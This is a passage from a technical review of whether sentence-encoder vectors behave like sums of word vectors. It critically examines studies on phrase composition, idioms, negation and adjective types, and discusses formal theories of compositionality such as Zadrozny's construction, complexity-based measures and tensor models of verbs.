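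| Weighted sum plus constant | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Small neural network | 0.38 | 0.23 |

Liu and Neubig conclude that phrase vectors have a fairly predictable structure, which a weighted sum plus a constant captures best. The small network hardly improves on the weighted sum, so there is little sign of a consistent nonlinear rule, at least not one that this network could learn.

However, the right part's vector alone predicts the phrase's vector almost as well as the weighted sum does, and better than the plain sum. This is largely because of how the trees split phrases. Typical splits are "in" plus "american romance", or "he" plus a long predicate, so the right part often contains nearly the whole phrase. Predicting a phrase from all but its first word is a weak test of composition. The split also explains why longer phrases fit better when BERT's token vectors are averaged (a rank correlation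 of 0.71 between length and fit), since one missing word matters less in a long phrase.

The fixed weights would cause some of the remaining error even if no words interacted. In a perfectly additive encoder with mean pooling, ignoring the special tokens, the vector for a phrase with a one-word part and a nine-word part would be one tenth of the first part's vector plus nine tenths of the second's. A phrase with two five-word parts would need equal weights, so no single pair of weights fits both phrases.

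*Syntax-guided Neural Module Distillation to Probe Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (Pandey, 2023) extends this approach to whole sentences. Each grammatical rule, such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase", has its own small network, or module, which turns the vectors of the parts into a vector for the whole. Pandey connected the modules according to each sentence's parse tree and trained them together to reproduce the encoder's sentence vector. If all the modules are linear, each word's vector is multiplied by a series of matrices fixed by the word's place in the tree, so the result is a role-indexed sum in which that place is the word's role.

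Pandey divided the squared error on unseen sentences by the average squared distance between two sentence vectors:

| Encoder | Linear modules | Two-layer modules |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, [CLS] | 0.765 | 0.625 |
| MPNet | 0.606 | 0.538 |
| GTR-T5, base | 0.541 | 0.499 |

Pandey interprets these scores as the share of variance that the modules fail to explain, and suggests that much of the composition that follows grammar is linear. The scale does not support that interpretation. The average squared distance between two vectors from the same set is twice their variance, because both vectors deviate from the mean. A program that always gave the average sentence vector would therefore score about 0.5. The GTR-T5 modules do about as well, and the BERT modules do worse.

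The failure probably has more to do with the small amount of data than with the encoders. Pandey had 1,250 sentences to train 273 modules of about a million parameters each, and kept the learning rate chosen with BERT. The ranking of the encoders may still be meaningful, since those trained to compare sentences do better than BERT's [CLS] vector. But the experiment can't establish that composition is linear in any of them.

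### When both phrases contain the same words

Two phrases that share words usually have similar meanings, so a plain sum of word vectors can predict their similarity from the shared words alone. In *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, Yu and Ettinger (2020) measured how much of BERT's apparent ability to represent phrase meaning remains when shared words can't help. They tested BERT and four related models on 3,345 pairs of two-word phrases that people had rated for similarity. The cosines between the models' phrase vectors correlated strongly with the ratings, especially when the phrase vector was an average of token vectors.

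They then kept only the 410 pairs in which the second phrase reverses the words of the first. People gave "adult female" and "female adult" a similarity of 0.812, but "law school" and "school law" only 0.382. On these pairs the correlation was often close to zero, and it stayed below 0.3 for every model even when the phrases appeared inside sentences.

A plain sum would rate every reversed pair as identical. The encoders do distinguish the two phrases in a pair, but the differences bear little relation to the ones people notice. This result doesn't measure additivity, because a role-indexed sum, in which a word's vector depends on its role, could reproduce some of the human ratings, and an encoder with large interactions between words would also score zero if those interactions reflected something other than meaning. Many of the reversed phrases are barely acceptable English, so few like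 them will have appeared in the models' training data.

In their other test, Yu and Ettinger trained a classifier to tell from two phrase vectors whether the phrases were paraphrases. Accuracy was very high on ordinary pairs. When every pair shared exactly half its words, accuracy fell to just above the 50% expected from guessing, or to about 60% at best with sentence context. In one item, "communication infrastructure" is a paraphrase of "telecommunications infrastructure" but not of "data infrastructure".

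Yu and Ettinger attribute the fall to a lack of information about composed meaning. But a sum of good word vectors should do reasonably well on an item like this, because "communication" is closer in meaning to "telecommunications" than to "data". The classifier evidently failed to use even the similarity between single words. Its input was the two vectors side by side, and it had to learn to compare them from fewer than 9,000 training pairs. SBERT's classifier also receives the difference between the two vectors. The low accuracy may therefore be due as much to the classifier as to the encoders.

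A third test used verbs with several senses. The vector for "horse ran" should be closer to "gallop" than to "dissolve", and the reverse should hold for "color ran". The models did well, but "horse" by itself is already closer to "gallop", so a plain sum could pass the test too. In BERT, the vector at "ran" also tended to move towards the right sense. As with uniform attention, this could happen merely because information about the horse has moved to the verb's position.

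In a follow-up, *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers*, Yu and Ettinger (2021) trained the same models further on tasks that seem to require attention to structure. One was to decide whether two sentences with nearly the same words are paraphrases. This training mostly failed to improve the correlations on reversed phrases and often lowered them slightly, although BERT reached 80% accuracy on the paraphrase task. This may be because the task can be partly solved with a shortcut. Sentences whose swapped words had moved only a short distance were more often paraphrases, and a simple classifier that used only this distance was right 71% of the time.

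The other task was to judge the sentiment of phrases of many lengths. Training on it raised BERT's best correlation on reversed phrases from about 0.2 to about 0.39, with a sharp peak in the [CLS] vector at the fourth layer. Accuracy at identifying paraphrases stayed close to chance when half the words were shared, compared with more than 90% on ordinary pairs. So training can make phrase vectors more sensitive to how words combine, but the gain was small and appeared in only one of the two tests.

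### Idioms and compounds with unpredictable meanings

An encoder that represents idioms well should place "gravy train" far from any combination of the vectors for "gravy" and "train". Liu and Neubig tested this by matching idioms with ordinary phrases that have the same grammar and a similar frequency, such as "devil's advocate" with "baker's town". Three annotators rated about a thousand phrases from 1 (the parts do not explain the meaning) to 3 (they explain it fully).

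For each phrase, Liu and Neubig compared this rating with how well the weighted sum plus constant predicted the model's vector. The rank correlation was −0.02 for BERT's [CLS] vector and 0.13 for the average of its token vectors. The highest was 0.19, for RoBERTa's [CLS] vector. They also compared matched pairs in which one phrase was an idiom that people had rated as less compositional. The idiom had the worse fit in 45.6% of pairs for BERT's [CLS] vector, slightly below chance, and in 60% for the best model.

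Idioms fit about as well as literal phrases, so a good linear fit is no sign that BERT encodes a phrase's meaning as the sum of its words' meanings. Phrase length affected the fit in most of the models but had no significant effect on people's ratings. In a related test, people judged that "gas" contributes more to the meaning of "noble gas", while RoBERTa's vector for the phrase was closer to "noble". The lack of a surrounding sentence in the models' input limits these comparisons. Annotators were told to choose the idiomatic meaning where a phrase had two, but the input gave the models no indication of which meaning was intended.

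*A Systematic Search for Compound Semantics in Pretrained BERT Architectures* (Miletic and Schulte im Walde, 2023) found that context matters a great deal when estimating a compound's literalness from BERT's vectors. The study used 280 English compounds that people had rated for literalness on a scale from 0 to 5. "Health insurance" scored 4.40 and "guinea pig" 0.24. "Flea market" scored 1.52 overall, but its individual words scored 0.38 for "flea" and 4.71 for "market". Miletic and Schulte im Walde collected up to 1,000 sentences for each compound and tried 41,496 ways of estimating its literalness.

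The rank correlations with the ratings ranged from −0.649 to 0.706. An earlier attempt with BERT had reached 0.37, while the best result with word2vec was 0.726, on a subset of 180 compounds. The choice of layer and the choice of vectors to compare mattered most. The first layer gave the best results. Averaging the last four layers, a common choice in earlier work, never gave a correlation above 0.248.

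The successful estimates compared the vectors at the compound's two words with the average vector of the surrounding words. Sentences about health insurance tend to contain words related to health and to insurance, but sentences about guinea pigs seldom have much to do with Guinea or pigs. In the first layer, the vector at "pig" is still close to that of the ordinary word, so the mismatch is easy to detect. The method doesn't predict the compound's vector from its parts, so its success doesn't show how well addition fits. The correlation of 0.706 is also somewhat too high, because Miletic and Schulte im Walde chose their best setting using the same 280 compounds. The average correlation across all settings that used only the first layer was 0.373.

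Buijtelaar and Pezzelle (2023), in *A Psycholinguistic Analysis of BERT's Representations of Compounds*, found that the higher layers represent compound meaning best. Their measures concern how much each part contributes to the compound's meaning and how far a reader could recover that meaning from the parts. The two findings can both be right, since early layers are useful for detecting that a literal word doesn't fit its context, and later layers for representing what the compound means once context has affected it.

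Some of the mechanisms that produce such effects can be observed in text-generating models. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) traced the parts of transformer language models that process idioms and found attention heads that are often active across different idioms. It also found that processing in earlier layers strengthened attention between the words of an idiom. Both mechanisms involve attention weights that depend on the words, so both can create interactions. One could test how much of this reaches the sentence vector by applying the interaction contrast to "kicked the bucket", "kicked the ball", "dropped the bucket" and "dropped the ball". "Dropped the ball" can also be an idiom, so the sentences would have to make clear which meaning applies.

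## Negation and modifiers: where meaning does not add up

The word "not" is harder for a sum of word vectors to capture than idioms such as "kicked the bucket", which people have to memorise as exceptions. Although "not" follows regular rules, its effect on meaning depends on what it negates, just as the effect of an adjective such as "fake" depends on the noun it modifies. To represent these effects fully, an encoder would need interactions between words even in literal sentences.

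### One shift for every negation

In an additive encoder, inserting "not" shifts the sentence vector by the same amount in every sentence. If we ignore the change in the positions of later words, this means

$$s(\text{door is not open})-s(\text{door is open})=s(\text{door is not closed})-s(\text{door is closed})$$

The meanings change in opposite directions. Negating "The door is open" takes us from an open door to a closed one, and negating "The door is closed" takes us back. Suppose that one coordinate represented the state of the door, with 1 for open and −1 for closed:

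| | without "not" | with "not" |
|---|---|---|
| **open** | 1 | −1 |
| **closed** | −1 | 1 |

The interaction contrast is 4. Every row and column averages 0, so the best sum predicts 0 for all four sentences and explains none of the variation.

A sum can still contain all the information a reader needs. If the adjective sets the first coordinate and "not" sets the second, then "open" could be (1, 0), "not open" (1, 1), "closed" (−1, 0) and "not closed" (−1, 1). These vectors are additive, and a program can work out whether the door is open by reversing the sign of the first number whenever the second is 1. But a search by distance would wrongly treat "not open" as more similar to "open", at distance 1, than to "closed", at distance 2.2.

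Reversing the whole vector isn't a good model of negation either, since it would reverse the topic too. *Towards logical negation for compositional distributional semantics* (2020) reviews several alternatives, including the argument that negation should change only part of the vector, because "not red" is still a colour. Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013), in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*, proposed separating a word's domain (such as colour) from its value (such as red), so that negation could leave the domain alone. Double negation, as in their title, is another problem for sums, because adding "not" twice would shift the vector twice in the same direction, although in logic the second negation cancels the first.

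The reversal is easy to see in sentiment. *Linguistically Regularized LSTMs for Sentiment Classification* (2016) compared a network's sentiment scores for phrases with and without a negator, such as "interesting" and "not interesting". Negators turned very positive phrases negative and very negative phrases positive, which no constant shift of the score can do. The network had a separate transformation matrix for each negation word, so a negator's effect could depend on the phrase.

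Bhathena, Willis and Dass (2020), in *Evaluating Compositionality of Sentence Representation Models*, turned sentiment changes into a test for sentence encoders. They took 353 pairs of sentences from Yelp reviews with the same content but opposite sentiment, and trained a classifier on each encoder's vectors. Their polarity sensitivity score is the share of pairs in which the classifier judges both sentences correctly:

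$$\mathrm{PSS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_n=y_n\ \text{and}\ \hat z_n=z_n\right]$$

Here $y_n$ and $z_n$ are the true sentiments of the two sentences, and the hats mark the classifier's predictions. BERT scored 59.5% with its weights frozen and 73.7% after training on the task. An encoder that starts from an average of word vectors scored 62.3% and 69.4%, so the test hardly requires a model to capture interactions between words. Many of the pairs differ in a word that carries the sentiment by itself, and a sum of word vectors can capture a change from "great" to "terrible".

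Bhathena and colleagues also adapted Andreas's tree reconstruction error to sentences, which ranked the encoders in nearly the opposite order, with the averaging encoder as the most compositional. They suggested that reconstruction error tests whether a whole equals a combination of its parts, while the sentiment score tests sensitivity to a meaningful change.

### How constant the shift is in real encoders

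*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured how "not" shifts vectors in the text encoder of an image-text model by subtracting the vector for "X" from the vector for "not X". The difference was 31% as long as the vectors. Differences for separate concepts had an average cosine of 0.62 with each other, compared with 0.89 for replacing one subject with another in Zhang and McCoy's ModernBERT example. The encoders and texts differ, but the comparison fits the idea that "not" interacts with its neighbours more than an ordinary noun does.

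Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, found that negation shifts some coordinates of BERT sentence vectors consistently. They averaged the token vectors of each sentence in 1,000 pairs such as "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful". The clearest shift was in coordinate 544, which tended to be higher in negated sentences. A linear classifier that used only the most informative coordinates identified the negated sentences with 93% accuracy. This is expected with mean pooling, because the average includes the token vector of "not".

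The same coordinates also differ between sentences without "not". Karwa and Singh used the best coordinates for negation to separate pairs such as "She passed the exam" and "She failed the exam" with 89.5% accuracy. Part of the shift may therefore represent bad news rather than negation. If so, the shift should shrink or reverse in "The project is not a failure", and a sample that mostly negates good news would make it look more constant than it is.

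Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, tried to predict the vector of a negated sentence from the vector of the original, using a method that lets the direction of the shift depend on the starting sentence. On negated sentences in seven languages, the predicted vectors had an average cosine of 0.788 with the real ones. In their English tests, adding the same average shift to every sentence did about as well. Both methods scored 0.97 on a collection of grammatical contrasts. On a collection of related sentences, the average shift scored 0.83 and the more flexible method scored 0.84.

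These cosines are hard to interpret without a baseline, which is the cosine between a sentence and its own negation. This baseline can be very high. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) further trains encoders on negated and hedged sentences, partly because pairs such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" had high similarity. A prediction that scores 0.79 might therefore be worse than leaving the vector unchanged.

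### Negation in similarity scores

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, examined these similarities in ten encoders. In one of them, the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" had a cosine of 0.82 with a close paraphrase but 0.94 with its own negation. Across the pairs that people had rated as near-paraphrases, eight recent encoders placed the paraphrase closer than the negation in 77% of cases. The widely used sentence-trained version of MPNet did so in 71%.

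A high score for a negated sentence isn't necessarily a mistake. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" have the same topic, and a search engine may well need to return both. Cao suspected that encoders contain information about negation but give it little weight, and tested this by reweighting the coordinates without retraining the encoder. Let $\bar v_k$ be the average amount that coordinate $k$ adds to the paraphrase's cosine advantage over the negation. The weight of that coordinate is

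$$w_k=\frac{e^{a\bar v_k}}{\sum_j e^{a\bar v_j}}$$

where a larger $a$ puts more emphasis on negation. On a harder benchmark that combines negation with antonyms, weights learned from 1,000 examples raised the average accuracy of the eight recent encoders from 59% to 75%. MPNet rose from 32%, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing, to 46%. The encoders did not change, so the extra accuracy came from information already in their vectors.

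This benchmark can say something about additivity too, because a sum has a limit on problems of this kind. Suppose an encoder has to find the paraphrase of "The door is not closed" among "The door is open", "The door is closed" and "The door is not open". The right answer drops "not" and changes the adjective, while each wrong answer makes only one of these changes. Write $n$ for the vector of "not" and $d$ for the vector of "open" minus that of "closed". In an additive encoder, the squared distances from the original sentence are

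$$\|d-n\|^2\ \text{(right)},\qquad \|n\|^2\ \text{and}\ \|d\|^2\ \text{(wrong)}$$

For the mirror-image problem, which starts from "The door is not open", the right answer is at squared distance $\|d+n\|^2$. The average of $\|d-n\|^2$ and $\|d+n\|^2$ is $\|d\|^2+\|n\|^2$, which is more than the squared distance to either wrong answer, so the encoder can solve at most one of the two problems. Reweighting the word vectors doesn't help, because the sentence vector is still a sum.

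On a benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of problem, an additive encoder that compares by distance could score at most 50%. MPNet scored 46%, which is within that limit. The recent encoders averaged 75%, well above it, and Cao reached 87% with a reweighted encoder built on the language model Qwen2. These higher scores are good evidence that "not" interacts with adjectives in the newer encoders. The limit is only approximate for real tests, because they use cosines and may contain more problems of one kind than the other.

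Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, found a larger effect of training. They gave the same MPNet encoder a term, its dictionary definition, and the same definition with "not" inserted, such as "is not a warm-blooded vertebrate". They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct definition gets a higher score with its term than a randomly chosen altered one. The frozen encoder, which had not been trained for this task, scored 0.470, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

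Training the encoder on 3.3 million pairs of synonyms, terms and definitions from the dictionaries WordNet and Wiktionary raised the score to 0.980. The training included hard negatives, which are wrong definitions that closely resemble the right ones. A similar encoder trained without them reached only 0.528, so learning which terms and definitions belong together did little to help with negation.

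The test inserts "not" by the same rule as the training did, so the encoder may have learned to give a low score to any definition in which "not" follows the first verb. A sum of word vectors can also produce low scores for these definitions. If the vector for "not" is at right angles to the rest of the definition and to all the terms, and twice as long as the rest of the definition, adding it divides every cosine by $\sqrt5$, turning 0.8 into 0.36. The original 0.470 is equally compatible with a sum in which "not" has a short vector. To detect interaction, the test would need definitions that are correct only with "not", such as "a man who is not married" for "bachelor".

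### Five kinds of modifier

Adjectives raise the same problem in varying degrees. Formal semantics, which describes meanings with the tools of logic and set theory, distinguishes five ways in which a modifier can affect a noun:

| Type | Example | What the modifier does | Could one constant shift imitate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersective | red ball | selects things that are both red and balls | largely |
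| Subsective | skilful surgeon | selects surgeons who are good at surgery | only the general idea of skill |
| Relational | electric car | adds an unstated relation, here "powered by" | only if the relation is always the same |
| Modal | alleged thief | leaves open whether the person is a thief | it can mark doubt |
| Privative | fake gun | excludes the thing from the set of guns | it can mark fakeness |

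Addition suits intersective adjectives best. A red ball is both red and a ball, so we can test for one by multiplying two yes-or-no values, one for "red" and one for "ball". If we replace these values with probabilities, logarithms can turn the product into a sum, as in the derivation for "king" and "queen".

Which abilities "skilful" describes depends on the noun, so a skilful surgeon who also plays the violin need not be a skilful violinist. *Toward a Functional Geometric Algebra for Natural Language Semantics* (2026) makes the same point about "good", which in "good knife" means good as a knife. It argues that addition can't adapt the adjective to the noun, and that giving each adjective a single matrix is also inadequate because the matrix is the same for every noun. The objection to matrices seems too strong, because a fixed matrix can respond to information in the noun's vector. For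 example, it can turn "used for cutting" into "cuts well", so the shift can differ between a knife and a pencil.

Modal and privative adjectives resemble "not". A constant shift could mark a gun or a passport as fake, but what follows from being fake depends on the noun. A fake gun doesn't fire and a fake passport isn't valid, though both look like the real thing. "Electric" is difficult for a different reason, because its relation to the noun changes. An electric car runs on electricity, while an electric company sells it.

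*Montague semantics and modifier consistency measurement in neural language models*, by Danilo Carvalho and colleagues (2025), connects this typology with the behaviour of language models. Mohr and colleagues take their five types from it and cite it as evidence that such distinctions remain difficult for current encoders. They then give a formal definition of success. An encoder $f$ is compositional for a modifier type $\tau$, within an error of $\varepsilon_\tau$, if there is a rule $\Phi_\tau$ such that

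$$\left\|f(m\circ_\tau h)-\Phi_\tau\big(f(m),f(h)\big)\right\|\le\varepsilon_\tau$$

for every valid combination of a modifier $m$ and a noun $h$. The phrase "fake gun" is then within $\varepsilon_\tau$ of a prediction from the separate vectors for "fake" and "gun".

If $\Phi_\tau$ is addition, this tests whether standalone vectors add up. But the definition allows $\Phi_\tau$ to be any rule, even the lookup table that Mohr and colleagues use in a proof, so Andreas's warning about overly flexible rules applies. Mohr and colleagues don't measure $\varepsilon_\tau$, so their experiments can't show which modifier types have small errors.

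### Finding paraphrases of modified nouns

What Mohr and colleagues measured was how often the encoder could find a phrase's paraphrase among 4,000 candidates, such as "a car that is red" for "red car". The table gives the share of phrases for which the correct paraphrase came first, before and after the training on dictionary pairs with hard negatives:

| Modifier type | Frozen encoder | After training | Change |
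|---|---|---|---|
| Intersective | 0.332 | 0.403 | +0.071 |
| Subsective | 0.229 | 0.279 | +0.050 |
| Relational | 0.356 | 0.194 | −0.162 |
| Modal | 0.194 | 0.196 | +0.002 |
| Privative | 0.065 | 0.070 | +0.005 |
| All | 0.235 | 0.234 | −0.001 |

Their explanation is that synonyms and definitions teach the encoder which expressions refer to the same things. This helps when a modifier narrows the set of things the noun refers to, but it doesn't teach the encoder the unstated relation in "electric car". They also report losses for intensional modifiers (the modal and privative types), but the table shows almost no change for either type.

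The theory behind the experiment predicts that the types get harder in the order the table lists them. The frozen encoder didn't follow this order, since it did best on relational phrases. The drop after training is still large, but it comes from a single training run, and differences between the paraphrases may explain some of the gaps between types.

Some of the answers counted as errors are reasonable. For "alleged culprit", the trained encoder ranked "purported culprit" first, but the benchmark accepted only "not proven culprit". For "dirty cup", it chose "filthy cup" over "not clean cup". Adding word vectors would give the same result, because "dirty" and "filthy" have similar vectors, while the sum of "not" and "clean" may not be close to either. But an encoder that represented the meaning perfectly might also choose "filthy cup", so these answers don't distinguish such an encoder from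 a sum of word vectors.

Paraphrase scores depend on which phrases lie close together, whereas additivity depends on how the vectors change when one word changes. For example, Mohr and colleagues prove that if real guns and "fake gun" both lie close to "gun", then "fake gun" must also lie close to real guns. This conflict arises from similarity itself, so an encoder faces it whether or not its vectors are sums.

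For additivity, the relevant quantity is the interaction contrast

$$[f(\text{fake gun})-f(\text{gun})]-[f(\text{fake passport})-f(\text{passport})]$$

If encoders reflect the typology, the contrast should be larger for "fake" than for "red", after correcting for the overall size of each adjective's shift. Nagar and colleagues' grid of 625 adjective–noun phrases would suit this test if it included modal and privative adjectives.

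### Adjectives in text-generating models

A model's performance on adjective tasks doesn't always match the quality of the information in its vectors. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compared the two in twelve text-generating models from the Llama 2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2 families. One task was to decide whether a sentence with an adjective implies the same sentence without it. "The runner set a new record" implies that the runner set a record, but "The alleged thief was arrested" doesn't imply that a thief was arrested. Another task tested whether an adjective still applies when the noun is replaced with a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. A third used compounds such as "trenchcoat", which names a kind of coat, and "turncoat", which doesn't.

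The models' answers were erratic. On the first task, the smaller Llama 2 model scored 78.0, but the version trained to follow instructions scored 18.0. Larger models did not consistently do better. By contrast, classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors predicted the right answers to the first two tasks better than chance across models and layers. Similarities between internal vectors also gave above-chance results for the compounds. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably encode compositional information but don't consistently use it in their answers.

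The contrast may be partly an effect of the tests. Three models scored exactly 78.49 on the first task, and five scored exactly 33.33 on the second. These identical scores suggest that the models gave the same answer to every question, possibly because of a problem with the prompts. The classifiers, meanwhile, learned from labelled examples. Dhar and colleagues also caution that finding information in a vector doesn't show that the model uses it.

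The first two tasks also don't require any interaction between adjective and noun. "Alleged" usually blocks the inference and "new" usually permits it, whatever the noun, so a classifier could succeed by recognising the adjective. The same is true of "red" and "small" in the second task. A sum of word vectors would contain enough information to identify the adjective, even though it could not represent how "alleged" changes the meaning of "thief".

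## What the results imply for compositional semantics

Compositionality allows meanings to combine by operations other than addition, so the trouble sums have with words such as "not" and "alleged" does not by itself show that compositionality fails. Szabó (2008), in *The Case for Compositionality*, notes that people always understand the principle with a tacit "that's all" at the end, meaning that only the meanings of the parts and the way they fit together may affect the meaning of the whole.

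To make this exact, let $m$ assign a meaning to every expression, and let $F$ be a grammatical operation, such as joining a subject to a verb. Then $m$ is compositional if every $F$ has a matching operation $r_F$ on meanings, such that

$$m\big(F(e_1,\dots,e_k)\big)=r_F\big(m(e_1),\dots,m(e_k)\big)$$

Combining the words and then interpreting the result must give the same meaning as interpreting the words and then combining their meanings. Mathematicians call a map that preserves structure in this way a homomorphism. If $r_F$, the operation that combines the meanings, adds its inputs, then $m$, the map from expressions to meanings, is additive.

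The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Compositionality* formally state an equivalent substitution test, in which replacing any constituent with a synonym must preserve the meaning of the whole. If "lawyer" and "attorney" mean the same, so must "The lawyer slept" and "The attorney slept". A single failing pair refutes compositionality, since $r_F$ would have to give two results for the same inputs.

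The substitution test is useless for a sentence encoder if we treat its vectors as meanings. Two words would then be synonyms only if their vectors were identical, which practically never happens when each vector has 768 decimal numbers. With no synonyms to substitute, the encoder passes the test however it computes its vectors.

The formula above also requires composition to be local, meaning that each phrase gets its meaning from its immediate parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) distinguishes this from a weaker, global version, in which all the words and the entire structure of a sentence together determine its meaning. BERT mixes all the tokens in every layer rather than computing a vector for "the old dog" and then combining it with one for "slept", so only the global version describes how it works. Liu and Neubig predicted each phrase's vector from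 the vectors of its two immediate parts, which in effect measured how nearly the local version holds anyway.

### When any function will do

The principle has a well-known weakness, which is that it puts no limit on $r_F$. As Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proved in 1994, any assignment of meanings can become compositional if we encode it suitably. For an arbitrary $m$, he constructs new meanings $\mu$ with two properties:

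$$\mu(s\cdot t)=\mu(s)\big(\mu(t)\big),\qquad \mu(s)(s)=m(s)$$

Each new meaning is a function. Applying the function for $s$ to the function for $t$ gives the new meaning of the combined expression, and applying the function for $s$ to the expression $s$ itself gives the old meaning of $s$.

The construction amounts to a large table. Zadrozny's example is "high seas", whose meaning has little to do with height. The new meaning of "high" has one entry for "wall", which gives the usual meaning of "high wall", and another for "seas", which gives the open sea. This makes the idiom formally compositional, although nobody could work out its meaning from other uses of "high".

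One reply is that the new meanings are not really meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone could learn all of $\mu$ without knowing what any expression means. Westerståhl (1998) criticized such proofs in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, and Lappin and Zadrozny answered him and other critics in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*. This dispute matters less for sentence encoders, because the encoder fixes the vectors and a parser fixes the grammar. Only the function that combines the vectors remains free, so a useful test has to restrict it.

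Zadrozny proposed such a restriction himself. He calls a semantics systematic if its combining functions belong to a chosen class, and illustrates this with numerals. If a grammar builds numerals by adding a digit $D$ to the right of a numeral $N$, the value is $10N+D$. If it adds the digit to the left, the value is $D\times10^{\ell}+N$, where $\ell$ is the length of $N$. He proves that no polynomial in the values of $D$ and $N$ computes this second value.

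Leading zeros, which his grammar allows, make the problem worse. Both "5" and "05" have the value 5, but putting a 7 in front gives 75 in one case and 705 in the other. The substitution test fails, so no function of the values works at all. Yet the problem disappears if the meaning of a numeral includes its length:

$$(d,1),\ (n,\ell)\ \longrightarrow\ (d\times10^{\ell}+n,\ \ell+1)$$

Whether a simple combining rule exists can depend on what else the meanings contain. Sentence vectors encode information other than meaning, such as style and traces of word order, and this may allow a combining rule where the meanings alone would not.

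A restriction on the composition function has to be tight to rule anything out. Requiring the function to be computable isn't enough, since a computer can build Zadrozny's table. Allowing only polynomials isn't enough either, because with unlimited degree they can match any finite list of examples. But if the function must be a polynomial of degree one in two variables, three values can determine it and a fourth can refute it. Additivity can be tested in the same way because, if it holds, three of the sentence vectors in a grid of two subjects and two verbs determine the fourth.

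### Measuring how simple the function is

Instead of excluding complicated functions, one can charge for them. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, use Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. For a set of vectors $Z$ and the sentences $W$ that go with them, they define

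$$C^L(Z)=\frac{K(Z)}{K(Z\mid W)}=\frac{K(Z)}{K(f)+K(Z\mid W,f)}$$

Here the function $f$ turns sentences into vectors, and the last term is the information needed to correct its errors. The score is high if the vectors are complex but a short program can produce them from the sentences.

Zadrozny's table does poorly under this definition because of its size. For sentences of $M$ words from a vocabulary of $V$ words, a table may need $V^M$ entries, while a sum needs only $V$ word vectors and a line of code to add them. For the thousand sentences that Guo and colleagues tested, a table would hold 768,000 numbers. A role-indexed sum needs 28 free vectors, or 21,504 numbers, plus corrections for the interactions.

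The definition also makes compositionality a matter of degree. An idiom adds an entry to the program and lowers the score slightly. In one simulation, Elmoznino and colleagues gave a separate vector to each word, then to each pair of neighbouring words, then to longer groups. The score fell as the groups grew, as it should if larger groups mean more dependence on context.

Some results of the definition are harder to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Crypto-English, which is English except that "Elephants are grey" and "Julius Caesar was murdered on the ides of March" have exchanged meanings, along with all their synonyms. Intuitively, Crypto-English isn't compositional, but it would score almost the same as English because the exchange would add only a few lines to the program.

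The score also depends on the number of sentences. A program that produces the vectors can either list them in a table or contain the encoder, which for the smaller BERT has about 110 million weights. The table is much shorter for a thousand sentences, but at equal precision the network is shorter beyond about 143,000. From then on the denominator stops growing, while every new sentence still adds information to the numerator. Any fixed encoder that gives different sentences different vectors will eventually get a high score, so comparisons make sense only for equal numbers of sentences.

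Elmoznino and colleagues applied the measure to sentence vectors, but to compare languages, not encoders. They translated English photo captions into four other languages and used vectors from a multilingual sentence encoder to represent the captions' meanings. Since $K$ can't be computed exactly, they trained a network to predict each vector from its caption, one caption after another, and added up the information needed to correct its errors. The five languages scored roughly the same, with Japanese slightly ahead. This comparison assumes that the languages are equally expressive, and it doesn't provide an absolute measure of how simple the encoder's own function is.

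### Verbs as functions

Additivity is attractive mainly because it is one of the strictest possible restrictions. Each word has one vector per role, so seeing a word once in a role is enough to determine what it contributes to every other sentence where it has that role. If the sum were exact, one of the thousand sentences and the 27 that differ from it by a single word would determine the other 972.

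Formal semantics usually treats a transitive verb differently, as a function that needs a subject and an object before it yields a sentence meaning. Bob Coecke, Mehrnoosh Sadrzadeh and Stephen Clark carried this idea over to vectors in 2010. Their framework gives every word a grammatical type. A noun has type $n$, and a transitive verb has type $n^r s\,n^l$, which means that it yields a sentence ($s$) once it has a noun on each side. In "dogs chase cats", the nouns cancel the verb's two open places:

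$$n\,(n^r s\,n^l)\,n\ \to\ s$$

The types also determine the shapes of the representations. A noun is a vector, and a transitive verb is a tensor, here a three-dimensional table of numbers $C_{ijk}$. Entry $j$ of the sentence vector is

$$s_j=\sum_{i,k}C_{ijk}\,\text{dogs}_i\,\text{cats}_k$$

In 2010, Marco Baroni and Roberto Zamparelli represented each adjective as a matrix that turns one noun vector into another.

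The framework can reproduce classical logic. If the sentence vector has one entry for "true" and one for "false", the verb's tensor can simply record who chases whom. Grefenstette, Sadrzadeh and colleagues (2011), in *Concrete Sentence Spaces for Compositional Distributional Models of Meaning*, wanted a version that researchers could build from text. Their noun vectors count how often something is fluffy, ferocious and so on, and each entry of the sentence vector stands for a pair of such properties, one for the subject and one for the object. The verb then needs only a matrix. Using two of the five properties in their invented example, the matrix for "chase" is

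| | fluffy object | ferocious object |
|---|---|---|
| **fluffy subject** | 1 | 0 |
| **ferocious subject** | 7 | 1 |

With the properties in the same order, dogs are (3, 6) and cats are (7, 1). Each entry of the sentence vector is the matrix entry times the subject's value for the row and the object's value for the column. For "dogs chase cats", the entry for a ferocious subject and a fluffy object is 7 × 6 × 7 = 294, and the full vector is (21, 0, 294, 6). For "cats chase dogs", the vector is (21, 0, 21, 6). The cosine between the two sentence vectors is 0.74, whereas a plain sum would give 1.

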